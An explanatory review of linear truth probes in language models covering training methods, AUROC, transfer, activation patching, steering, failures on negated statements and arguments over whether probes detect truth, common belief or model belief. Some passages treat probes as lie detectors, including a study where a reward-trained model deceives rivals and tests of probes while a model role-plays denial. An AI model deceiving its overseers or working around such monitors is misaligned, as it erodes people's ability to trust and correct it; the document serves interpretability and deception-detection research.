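# What "truth" probes in language models measure: truth, likelihood, common belief or the model's own belief

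## Truth probes and the question of what they measure

A truth probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal computations to predict whether a statement the model is processing is true or false. A language model is a program that estimates which words are likely to come next in a text, and its designers don't build in a mechanism for labeling statements true or false. But since 2022, researchers have found that very simple probes can often sort true statements from false ones across many subjects and models, which led them to speak of a "truth direction" inside the model.

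The probes also fail in systematic ways. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, for instance, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes that did well on plain statements but worse than guessing on negated scientific facts. Such results leave it unclear whether the probes detected truth or only something that usually goes along with it, such as how ordinary a sentence sounds or how many people believe it.

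### From a statement to activations

A model first splits a statement into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers, which it then updates in a series of layers. Each layer recomputes a token's list from the previous layer's lists for that token and the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

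Information moves only forward through the sentence. Levinstein and Herrmann explain that in "The earth is round", the activation at "The" can't contain any information about "round", while the activation at "round" can contain information from the whole statement. Most truth probes therefore use the activation at the last word or at the full stop.

A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested five of the 32 layers of OPT-6.7b. Their classifier averaged 71% accuracy at layer 20 and 64% at the last layer. In very early layers, the truth signal can depend more on polarity (whether a sentence says "is" or "is not"). *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that at layer 7, a direction that depends on polarity explained about 38% of the truth-related variation, while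 one independent of polarity explained about 10%.

### How a linear probe learns

To train a probe, a researcher collects statements with known labels, runs each one through the model, and saves one activation per statement. The model itself stays fixed. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. With x for the activation, θ for the list of weights and b for a constant, logistic regression turns that sum into a number between 0 and 1:

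p(x) = σ(θ · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then searches for the θ and b that make the following quantity, added up over all the training statements, as small as possible:

−[ y log p(x) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(x)) ]

Here y is 1 for a statement labelled true and 0 for one labelled false. The quantity is near zero when p(x) is close to y and grows quickly as p(x) approaches the opposite label. The weights θ define the truth direction.

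Labels alone rarely determine that direction. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses 1,600 labelled statements to probe Llama 3.3 70B, where an activation holds 8,192 numbers. With so many more numbers than statements, many weightings fit the training data perfectly. Sturgeon and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, which picks out one of them.

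The other common method needs no search. It averages the activations of the true statements (μ⁺), averages those of the false statements (μ⁻), and subtracts:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Suppose each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then θ is (2, 0). The two averages score 6 and 2 along this direction, so the natural cutoff is halfway between them, at 4. A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5, so the probe classifies it as true. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) applies the same halfway rule to medical statements.

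In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) recommended this second method because logistic regression can miss the direction a researcher wants. If another feature partly overlaps with truth in activation space, logistic regression adjusts its weights to avoid the interference. This helps it classify the training statements but moves θ away from the direction along which the model may encode truth.

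### Accuracy, AUROC, transfer and intervention

Accuracy is the share of statements that fall on the correct side of the cut. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so it doesn't depend on the cut. If a probe assigns 0.9 and 0.4 to two true statements and 0.6 and 0.1 to two false ones, its accuracy with a cut at 0.5 is 50%, no better than guessing. But the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the probe's AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. An AUROC of 0 means that the probe ranks every pair backwards, which takes as much information as ranking them all correctly.

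Transfer means testing a probe on a kind of statement that was not in its training data. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, showed why this matters by training classifiers on only the wording of Marks and Tegmark's statements, with no language model involved. On sentences such as "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", these classifiers reached 97 to 99% accuracy, because the numbers are all between fifty-one and ninety-nine and a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true. A probe with the same score on the same sentences would therefore prove very little. Garg then tested the wording classifier on statements about what Spanish words mean, and its accuracy fell to 49%. Marks and Tegmark's probes, trained on the same number sentences, reached 97% on the Spanish statements, so they had picked up something beyond the wording.

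Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by intervening on its activations. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two statements, each followed by the verdict TRUE or FALSE, then a third statement with no verdict. While the model processed a false third statement, they added θ to its activations and checked whether the verdict moved towards TRUE. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, a difference-of-means direction learned from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. The logistic regression direction from the same data scored 0.33, although the two probes classified the test statements about equally well.

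More recent work uses the same method. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, asked models whether a proposed answer was correct and shifted their activations along a difference-of-means direction. Each unit of shift raised the odds of "Yes" over "No" about elevenfold on average, while shifts along random directions had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the direction affects the output, but it doesn't establish what the direction encodes. A model whose verdicts depended on a signal for "most people accept this" would respond the same way to a shift along that signal.

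### Where the practice came from

Early papers help explain why truth probes are discussed in terms of belief. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues worried that a model that learns to imitate human text may repeat human misconceptions, and that a model that learns to please human raters may produce errors the raters cannot catch. They hoped to find out what a model "knows" apart from what it says, using contrast-consistent search, a method that trains a probe without truth labels. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 labelled statements on six topics, from cities to chemical elements. They trained a small neural network, rather than a linear probe, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, and reported average accuracies of 71% to 83% depending on the model. Asking OPT-6.7b directly whether a statement was true, with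 a few worked examples in the prompt, was barely more accurate than guessing. They proposed that if the classifier indicated that a model "believes" the sentence it has just written is false, the system could flag the sentence or delete it and try again.

### Why a high score leaves the target open

Researchers hoped the probes would show what a model believes, but the labels recorded what the researchers took to be true. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) illustrates the problem with the sentence "The city of Bissau is in Congo". A person can check a map and label the sentence false, but a given model may have no information about Bissau. A probe with only two answers must still classify the sentence as true or false. A score of 0.5 doesn't show that the model is uncertain, since a weak probe would produce the same number.

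A more general difficulty is that training adjusts a probe until it agrees with the labels, so a probe for any property that matches the labels on the test statements scores as well as a probe for truth. Levinstein and Herrmann list candidates such as "true and free of negation", "true and commonly believed", "accepted by the scientific community" and "true or asserted in textbooks". A probe for any of these would have done very well on the early datasets. Larger datasets of the same kind do not help much, because researchers can only label statements they are sure about, and those tend to be statements everyone agrees on. Marks and Tegmark, who used only simple, uncontroversial facts, acknowledge that their data cannot separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Garg's control does not separate truth from common belief either, since the correct meaning of a Spanish word is both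 true and generally accepted.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, designed a task in which a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and must report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally trials the true bit and the required answer are identical, so a "truth" probe trained on those trials is also a "required answer" probe. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for them must add up to one. In a model that had learned through reward training to deceive rivals every time, the probe scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials, and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial recovered the true bit with an AUROC of 1.000, so the low truth score did not mean that the model had hidden or lost the truth. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and the model could copy the bit from the prompt,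 so the result is not evidence about what the model believes. It does show that a label that fits a probe on one dataset may not fit it on another.

### The rival descriptions

Taken at face value, a truth probe detects whether a statement describes the world correctly. Competing accounts replace truth with something else. One candidate is statement-likelihood, or how probable the model finds the wording as text. Another is plausibility, or how well the situation described fits what is usual or possible. A third is common belief, or consensus, which is what most people, or most experts, accept. A fourth is model belief, an internal state that carries information about a claim and that the model uses as its own assessment of it. On the standpoint account, the probe detects a judgement made from the point of view of some speaker, character or context. A model may also encode several of these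 at once. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths, and argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that broad and narrow truth directions exist side by side.

These accounts all give the same answer for "Tripoli is a city in Libya", but different answers for statements like the following. The entries for wording and plausibility are rough estimates.

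| Statement | True? | Probable wording? | Plausible situation? | Commonly believed today? | Another standpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is not in Canada. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | False for a resident of Paris, Ontario |
| Humans have exactly five senses. | Not strictly | Yes | Yes | Yes | True in a primary-school lesson |
| The luminiferous aether transmits light. | No | In old physics books | Not in present physics | No | True for a physicist of 1880 |
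| Frodo carried the One Ring. | Not of the real world | Yes | No | Only as a story | True within *The Lord of the Rings* |
| The platypus is venomous. | Yes, the male | Somewhat | Odd for a mammal | By zoologists, less so by the public | None obvious |
| Bissau is in Congo. | No | Somewhat | Yes | Few people have a view | None obvious |

The first row is based on Marks and Tegmark's finding that, after "The city of Paris is not in", a large Llama 2 model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, so the most likely country makes the sentence false. The aether example comes from Sturgeon and colleagues, who compared false statements that a historical figure would have accepted with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected. Both kinds are false today, so a probe that scores them differently must be responding to something besides present-day truth.

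Model belief has no column because the entry would depend on the model and would have to be measured first. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gives a working definition of a model's "default belief" as the position its ordinary assistant persona states consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The test collects five answers to each question and drops the questions the assistant gets wrong. This suits a study of whether probes can still find the default answer while the model plays a character who denies it. But the test cannot separate belief from truth, because the two agree on every question that remains. Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" as shorthand for what probes and behavioural tests show, and they acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead.

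Philosophers of science who study how people explain complex systems have observed that when researchers can't find the part that performs some function, they may have described the function wrongly. Similarly, if a probe fails on negated or fictional statements, researchers may have given the name "truth" to something else the model computes. But changing the description can also be a way to protect a claim that the evidence has refuted.

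## The case that models represent truth

The simplest explanation for a truth probe's success is that the model computes whether a statement is correct and the probe detects the result. If so, one direction in the model's activations should separate correct from incorrect statements whatever their topic or wording, and shifting an activation along that direction should change how the model treats a statement. Marks and Tegmark tested both predictions on Llama 2, Meta's family of models with 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters (7B, 13B and 70B). They used "truth" to mean only the factual correctness of simple declarative statements, which excludes answers to questions, insincere opinions and obedience to an instruction to answer wrongly.

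### Statements that differ mainly in truth

Each of their main datasets follows a single template, so little besides truth varies within it. For "The city of [city] is in [country]", they took cities with more than 500,000 inhabitants and wrote one true and one false statement about each. They sampled the countries for the false statements in proportion to how often each appeared in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" would have been true unusually often, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word. For the Spanish translations, Marks, who speaks Spanish, removed ambiguous words by hand.

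They were similarly careful to make half the compound statements true without making the truth of one part a clue to the truth of the other. In "It is the case both that A and that B", each part is true with probability 1/√2 (about 0.71), so both are true half the time. In "either A or B", each part is true with probability 1 − 1/√2 (about 0.29), so both are false half the time. For a harder test, they added three less tidy collections from earlier research, including 31,960 statements such as "Olaus Rudbeck spoke the language Swedish".

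### Finding where the information sits

To decide which activations to study, Marks and Tegmark used patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another. They gave the model two correctly labeled statements about cities, one TRUE and one FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the last statement true, and saved the activations. Finally, they reran the Chicago prompt many times, each time swapping in one activation from the Toronto run, and recorded log P(TRUE) − log P(FALSE) for the next word.

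In the 13B model, swaps at the city's name changed the verdict, as expected, since they replace Chicago with Toronto. Swaps at the very end of the prompt, where the model has already determined its next word, also changed it. Swaps over the statement's last word and full stop had the same effect, and these are more interesting because both prompts have the same tokens there ("Canada" and "."). Any difference between the activations must therefore come from what the model computed about the earlier words. Marks and Tegmark inferred that these activations store the statement's truth value. The swap could also have carried over other information about Toronto, so the experiment is better evidence of where the relevant information is stored than of what that information is. In the 70B model, the full stop played this role for statements about cities but not for statements about Spanish words.

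More generally, *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and Mueller, 2026) shows that the effect measured by patching includes interactions between the patched component and the rest of the model. In a well-studied GPT-2 circuit, patching overstated the importance of some components and missed others. The error grows as the patched activation gets further from the original. This is a bigger problem for judging how much of a verdict depends on one location alone than for choosing the location.

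### Separation without labels, and transfer

Marks and Tegmark next looked at the full-stop activations with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions along which data vary most. It uses no truth labels, and this time the prompt contained no verdicts or questions about truth. In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separated clearly along the top two directions. These directions show the largest sources of variation, whereas a probe with thousands of weights can find a faint pattern that plays little part in the model. The top direction for the cities dataset also separated true from false statements in several other datasets.

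The directions did not always align. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features such as the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the 70B model the direction was the same for both. A feature for "the first number is bigger" would produce the 13B pattern, because it would be present in true "larger than" statements and false "smaller than" statements. The probe scores that Garg compares fit this explanation. A difference-of-means probe trained only on "larger than" statements classified 7% of "smaller than" statements correctly in the 13B model and 55% in the 70B model.

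Training on both kinds of comparison removes most of the benefit of such a feature, because the feature helps on one half of the data and hurts on the other. The number-comparison probes that transferred to Spanish translations were trained this way, and in the 13B and 70B models the transfer held for every training method Marks and Tegmark used, with accuracies above 95%. This transfer is the best single piece of evidence for a general truth direction, because false statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" have almost no vocabulary, subject matter or grammar in common.

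### Changing the model's verdict

Marks and Tegmark's intervention, in which they added θ to the model's activations, used statements about Spanish words. They scaled θ so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. Their measure of the effect starts from the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE), written PD. With PD⁺ for true statements, PD⁻ for false ones and PD⁻\* for false ones after adding θ, the normalized indirect effect is:

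NIE = (PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

Suppose the average is 0.80 for true statements and −0.60 for false ones, and adding θ to the false statements raises their average to 0.59. That is a rise of 1.19 across a gap of 1.40, so the NIE is 0.85. The opposite test subtracted θ from true statements and measured how far their average fell towards that of the false ones.

| Direction learned from | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
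|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| "Larger than" only | Difference of means | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

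A direction learned from statements about cities therefore changed the model's verdicts about Spanish vocabulary almost completely. This is hard to explain if the model has a separate signal for each topic. But the table also shows that a probe's accuracy poorly predicts how much its direction influences the model's verdicts. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probe more accurate on Spanish words but cut the false-to-true effect in the 13B model from 0.71 to 0.26.

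The last row doesn't fit the truth account well. Marks and Tegmark built that direction as a control, from probable and improbable endings of ordinary text, but it moved false statements towards TRUE nearly as well as some of the truth directions did. They suggest this is because true Spanish statements are much more probable as text than false ones, but could not explain why a direction that classifies truth so badly steers so well. A later experiment by Ying and colleagues raises a different doubt. It separated general from domain-specific truth directions, and the domain-specific ones steered the model's answers substantially better.

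### Better models have more consistent directions

Marks and Tegmark's results improved with model size. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in a wider set of models. For each of six topics and eight Llama models, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same facts. They counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC was above 0.5.

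| Models | Topics on which the probe transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 of 6 |

Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed such failures on the probing methods. Bao and colleagues argue instead that weaker models have no consistent direction to find. In the stronger models, four kinds of probe, from difference of means to a small neural network, performed about equally well, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of probe. But the bar for success was low, because an AUROC of 0.51 would have passed. The models also differ in size, training data and fine-tuning, so the experiment can't show which of these produces the consistency.

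A control experiment tested whether a probe could produce the separation by itself. It replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random numbers and trained probes on statements about animals. The AUROCs fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the separation comes from the model's training.

Probes trained on simple statements also carried over to question answering. Bao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each trivia question 20 times, and 55% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted four-fifths of the answers, and 64% of those were correct. On multiple-choice questions from 57 school and professional subjects, the statement probes generally ranked answers better than probes trained on questions from the same test. A probe that had learned only the format of its training statements would not transfer in this way. The improvement on trivia is modest, though, and more than a third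 of the answers the probe accepted were wrong.

One reason for the trend may be that a probe cannot find a truth value that the model cannot work out. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared a full linear probe with a single direction found from pairs of true and false statements, using fourteen small models from six families. The larger the share of facts a model could not produce, the further the single direction fell behind the full probe. If the probes detected only sentence style, the number of facts a model has learned should make little difference. But a model that has learned more facts has usually also learned more about what people accept as fact, so the trend does not show whether the probes detect truth or common belief. Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture an overlap of the two.

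### How training could produce a truth direction

Language models may learn to track truth because it helps them predict text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. If a web page says the moon landing was a hoax, for example, its next claim is more likely to be false too. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore predict the next claim better.

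They built the smallest model in which this could happen. Each training example has four tokens, x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects such as "France" and y and y′ are attributes such as "Paris". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts but ignores whether the first pair is correct will be too confident about y′ in some examples and not confident enough in others. With many possible attributes, the saving from tracking this one bit of information approaches

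H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits per prediction. This is 1 bit when half the examples are true and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. The incentive is small when falsehoods are rare, but it doesn't disappear.

The model has a single layer. Write e(z) for the internal marker of an input token z, u(z) for a push towards z as the next output, and g(x) for the correct attribute of x. After training, the layer transforms the two tokens of the first pair roughly as follows, where the α and β are positive numbers:

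x → −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

y → α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

A subject thus adds a push towards its correct attribute and subtracts its own marker. An attribute adds the marker of the subject it belongs to and a push away from itself. The layer then averages the two contributions. Suppose every α and β is 1. For "France Paris", the France markers cancel, and so do the pushes towards and away from Paris. For "France Rome", all four terms remain: the France marker subtracted, the Italy marker added, a push towards Paris and a push away from Rome.

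At this stage, no linear probe can separate true pairs from false ones, because the leftover terms are different for every false pair. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that the next step, normalization, makes a linear probe possible. In this step, the model divides each activation by its length. Besides any leftover terms, the activation contains a marker for the current token and one for its position, each of length 1. In the simplest case, a true pair gives a total length of √2, or about 1.41. A false pair adds four leftover terms of length 0.5, for a total of √3, or about 1.73. After the division, the position marker has length 0.71 for a true pair and 0.58 for a false one. A probe that uses only the position marker, with a cutoff between these values, classifies every pair correctly.

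After a true pair, the same division enlarges the push towards the correct y′, which makes the next prediction more confident. After a false pair, the push towards the first subject's correct attribute isn't cancelled and is as strong as the push towards the correct y′, so the model becomes less certain.

When Ravfogel and colleagues trained all the parameters of a one-layer model on 99% true examples, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches. For a while it predicted the correct attribute even after a false pair. The linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, and around that time the model's confidence after false pairs began to fall. With no false examples, this model never developed the separation. Somewhat larger models trained on English sentences went through similar phases.

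The evidence that large models work this way is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the correct final word of a factual statement was about 4.6 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. When the preceding sentences were false, adding the difference between the average true and average false activations tended to raise the correct word's probability again. This test adds to Marks and Tegmark's because it did not ask the model to judge whether a statement was true. But in Pythia 6.9B, a linear signal for whether the preceding sentences were true grew gradually over many layers, and normalization did not seem to create it. The one-layer model therefore shows that prediction alone can produce a truth direction, but large models may develop one through a different mechanism.

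The evidence for the claim about ordinary text is also thin. In 2,913 news articles, Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labelled as certainly false appeared together about twice as often as expected by chance. But those labels record whether an event took place, so a true sentence such as "the talks did not resume" can contain an event labelled as false.

### Truth, or the kind of text this is?

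In the one-layer model, the hidden variable applies to the whole four-token example, so the direction could encode whether the text is reliable and only incidentally whether a statement is true. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) recounts a similar proposal about real models. Joshi and colleagues argued in 2024 that models group the writers of their training text into truthful and untruthful personas, and that this explains how truthful behaviour carries over from one context to another.

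The one-layer model cannot use style as a cue, because its training examples have no style. It can recognise an unreliable example only by comparing the attribute it reads with the one it has memorised. The check therefore applies to a particular statement, even though it is useful because of what it reveals about the next statement.

A probe that measured only the reliability of the surrounding text should misjudge true statements that follow false ones. Bao and colleagues placed five worked examples before each multiple-choice question. In one version all five answers were correct, and in another the last three were wrong. The probes performed almost identically in both, so they responded to the final answer rather than to the examples before it. Llama 3's predictions do depend on the surrounding text, as the experiment with false sentences showed, so a model may well track both the truth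 of a statement and the reliability of the text around it.

A harder problem for the word "truth" is that Ravfogel and colleagues define the correct attribute for a subject as the one that is frequent in the training data. If most of the examples paired Australia with Sydney, the same mechanism in the one-layer model would mark "Australia Sydney" as true and "Australia Canberra" as false. The direction measures agreement with what the model has memorised, which is only as accurate as the training text.

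Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether training favours truth when the text is evenly divided. Small models were trained on mathematical problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The measure was the correct solution's share of the combined probability that the model gave to it and all the wrong solutions the test could generate. A model that only copied the training frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, the share reached 59% in a model with 86 million parameters, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer. When the errors followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size, and the shortfall below 50% came from differences in length. However, one other false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in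 a solution, left the correct answer with a small advantage.

Krestnikov measured only the outputs of small models, not their internal directions. Even so, the results give little reason to expect training to correct an error that the training text repeats consistently. This hardly matters for the location of Tokyo, because nearly every text that mentions it is right. "Truth" is a fair name for what the direction tracks on such statements, as long as readers don't take it to imply an independent check on the facts.

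### Can any probe define truth?

There is also an argument that no probe could deserve the name, however well it performed. It adapts a theorem by the logician Alfred Tarski, which *Tarski's Undefinability Theorem and Diagonal Lemma* (2020) proves in a few lines. Give every sentence θ of arithmetic a code number, ⌜θ⌝. Suppose that some formula of arithmetic, Γ, holds for the codes of true sentences and no others. Then for every sentence θ:

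Γ(⌜θ⌝) ↔ θ

But arithmetic can express statements about its own code numbers, so we can construct a sentence λ that is equivalent to ¬Γ(⌜λ⌝), the statement that Γ does not hold for λ's own code number. Putting λ into the formula above gives λ ↔ Γ(⌜λ⌝) ↔ ¬λ, which is a contradiction, so no such Γ exists. *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025) gives the general result that no consistent, sufficiently expressive formal system can contain a truth predicate that applies to all its own sentences.

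Jansma, in *Truth is not a direction*, substitutes a probe for Γ and considers the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe scores it FALSE, and if it is false, the probe scores it TRUE, so the probe is wrong either way. Jansma concludes that no definable probe can exactly capture truth for a language rich enough to describe the probe and its outputs. English is rich enough, and the argument applies whether or not the probe is linear.

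One reply is to let truth come in degrees, which resolves some paradoxes but not others. If negation turns a score v into 1 − v, then "This sentence is not true" can consistently receive 0.5. Jansma's counterexample is "This sentence has truth score less than 0.5". A score of 0.5 or more would make that sentence plainly false, and a lower score would make it plainly true, so no score fits. Ruling out such sentences would restore consistency but limit what the language can express.

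The argument is valid, but its conclusion is narrower than the title suggests. A real probe gives Jansma's sentence a definite score. If the score is 0.3, which counts as FALSE, then the sentence is true and the probe is wrong. This is not a contradiction, because nothing guaranteed that the probe would be right. A second probe could classify the same sentence correctly, since the sentence refers only to the first. Similarly, nobody can correctly answer yes or no to "Will you answer no to this question?", but that doesn't show that people lack other knowledge, such as where Denver is.

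The theorem also concerns a predicate that works for every sentence of a language. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025), which treats Tarski's result as one case of a more general one, notes that it doesn't exclude truth for a restricted language, a truth predicate in a stronger language, or a partial predicate that fails for some sentences. Marks and Tegmark claimed only the first. Their statements about cities, numbers and Spanish words never mention a probe, so they can't include the kind of sentence Jansma needs. The argument does rule out a direction that gives the right answer for everything anyone can say in English. But it doesn't help us decide whether a probe for simple facts detects truth or common belief, because it would apply equally to any method of sorting sentences into true and false.

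Jansma accepts that truth probes are useful, and also tested the argument on a small scale. A probe for the model Qwen3.5-4B, trained on 120 sentences, classified 94% of 36 new ones correctly. It also scored harmless self-referring sentences such as "This sentence is written in English" accurately, but its scores for the paradoxical sentences were scattered. Its few mistakes on the 36 ordinary sentences were all in arithmetic, such as "five times seven is thirty-five", which involves no paradox. These mistakes are better evidence of what this probe had failed to learn than its scores for the paradoxical sentences.

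## Why probes fail on negated statements

Negation is a simple test for a truth probe because adding "not" to a sentence reverses its truth value and changes little else. Formal models of belief also assume that anyone who has a view on a claim has a view on its negation, so Levinstein and Herrmann checked whether probes that supposedly read a model's beliefs followed this rule, and found that the ones they tested did not.

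### The negation tests

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's neural-network probes for LLaMA 30B, an early 60-layer Meta model, and read the activation at the last word of each statement. They negated some of the scientific facts and some of the statements about companies, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". They trained one group of probes only on affirmative statements about other topics. They trained a second group on all the affirmative datasets, including the original versions of the test statements, and on negated statements from whichever of the two negated topics was not being tested.

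| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts, first group | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, second group | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies, first group | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, second group | 60% | 63% | 57% |

About half the negated statements were true, so guessing would have scored around 50%, and five of the first group's six scores were lower. A probe that judged about 82% of the original statements correctly but ignored "not" would give each negation the same verdict as its original, so it would get only about 18% of the negations right. The five scores lie between 18% and 50%, which suggests that "not" affected the probes' outputs, but not enough to reverse them.

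Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had learned some feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in slightly different sentences. The first group's results support this well. The second group's are weaker evidence because its training data for the facts test contained 550 negations and roughly 16,000 affirmative statements, so a feature that works only on affirmative statements would still have been right about most of it.

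### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that probes trained on affirmative statements pick up a mixture of two signals. In their model, the activation for statement j in dataset i is approximately

a_ij ≈ μ_i + τ_ij t_G + τ_ij p_i t_P

Each dataset covers one topic and one polarity, and μ_i is its average activation. The label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The label p is +1 for an affirmative dataset and −1 for a negated one. The vectors t_G and t_P are the same for every dataset and are fitted to the activations by least squares.

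Changing a statement from false to true always shifts its activation along t_G, the general truth direction. It also shifts the activation along t_P, the polarity-sensitive truth direction, but in opposite directions for affirmative and negated statements. True affirmative statements are therefore displaced from their dataset's average by t_G + t_P, and true negated statements by t_G − t_P.

Suppose that activations have only two numbers, with t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements then points along (1, 2). Scores are measured here from each dataset's average:

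| Statement | τ | p | Distance from average | Score along (1, 2) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cairo is in Egypt. | +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Cairo is in Peru. | −1 | +1 | (−1, −2) | −5 | −1 |
| Cairo is not in Peru. | +1 | −1 | (1, −2) | −3 | 1 |
| Cairo is not in Egypt. | −1 | −1 | (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

The probe ranks the affirmative statements perfectly and the negated ones exactly backwards, with an AUROC of 0. Its score for a true negated statement is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = −3. More generally, the result depends on

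(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe transfers to negated statements. If they are equally long, its accuracy on negated statements is at chance, and if t_P is longer, its labels are reversed.

Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem in this example. The average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0), which is t_G and classifies all four statements correctly (last column). If negations make up only 3% of the training data, as in Levinstein and Herrmann's second test, a difference-of-means probe points along about (1, 1.87) and still misclassifies the true negated statement, with a score of −2.7. Their neural networks could learn more complicated rules than this probe, which may be why their accuracy rose slightly above 50%.

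### A classifier based on the two directions

Bürger and colleagues used this account to build a classifier called TTPD ("Training of Truth and Polarity Direction"). As Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe it, the method first subtracts the average activation, then uses least squares to find a truth direction from the true and false labels. Next, it uses logistic regression to find a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It reduces each activation to its positions along these two directions and trains a final logistic regression on the two numbers. The second number lets the classifier use different cutoffs between true and false for affirmative and negated statements.

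The second direction is not t_P, despite the similar name. It shows whether a sentence is negated, which t_P does not.

After training on short labelled statements, TTPD classified new ones with 94% accuracy. Bürger and colleagues also tested it on 52 longer scenarios in which the model itself produced lies after reading some context, and report that it classified about 49 of them correctly (93.8%). In a LessWrong summary of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger gave a slightly higher figure for TTPD, 95%, against 79% for logistic regression and 73% for contrast-consistent search. The scenarios are few, but they are very unlike the training sentences, so the result is good evidence that the truth direction isn't tied to one sentence format.

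"Universal" in the paper's title means that Bürger and colleagues found the same two-dimensional pattern in several models, including versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma. It doesn't mean that the pattern covers every kind of statement. They say that finding a reliable way to tell whether a model treats a sentence as affirmative, negated or neither remains to be done.

### How the pattern changes from layer to layer

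The lengths of t_G and t_P vary between layers of a model. Marks and Tegmark plotted statements about cities and their negations at successive layers of Llama 2 13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for the original statements was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles around layer 12 and lined up in later layers. The formula gives this sequence if t_P starts out longer than t_G, the two become equal, and t_G then becomes longer.

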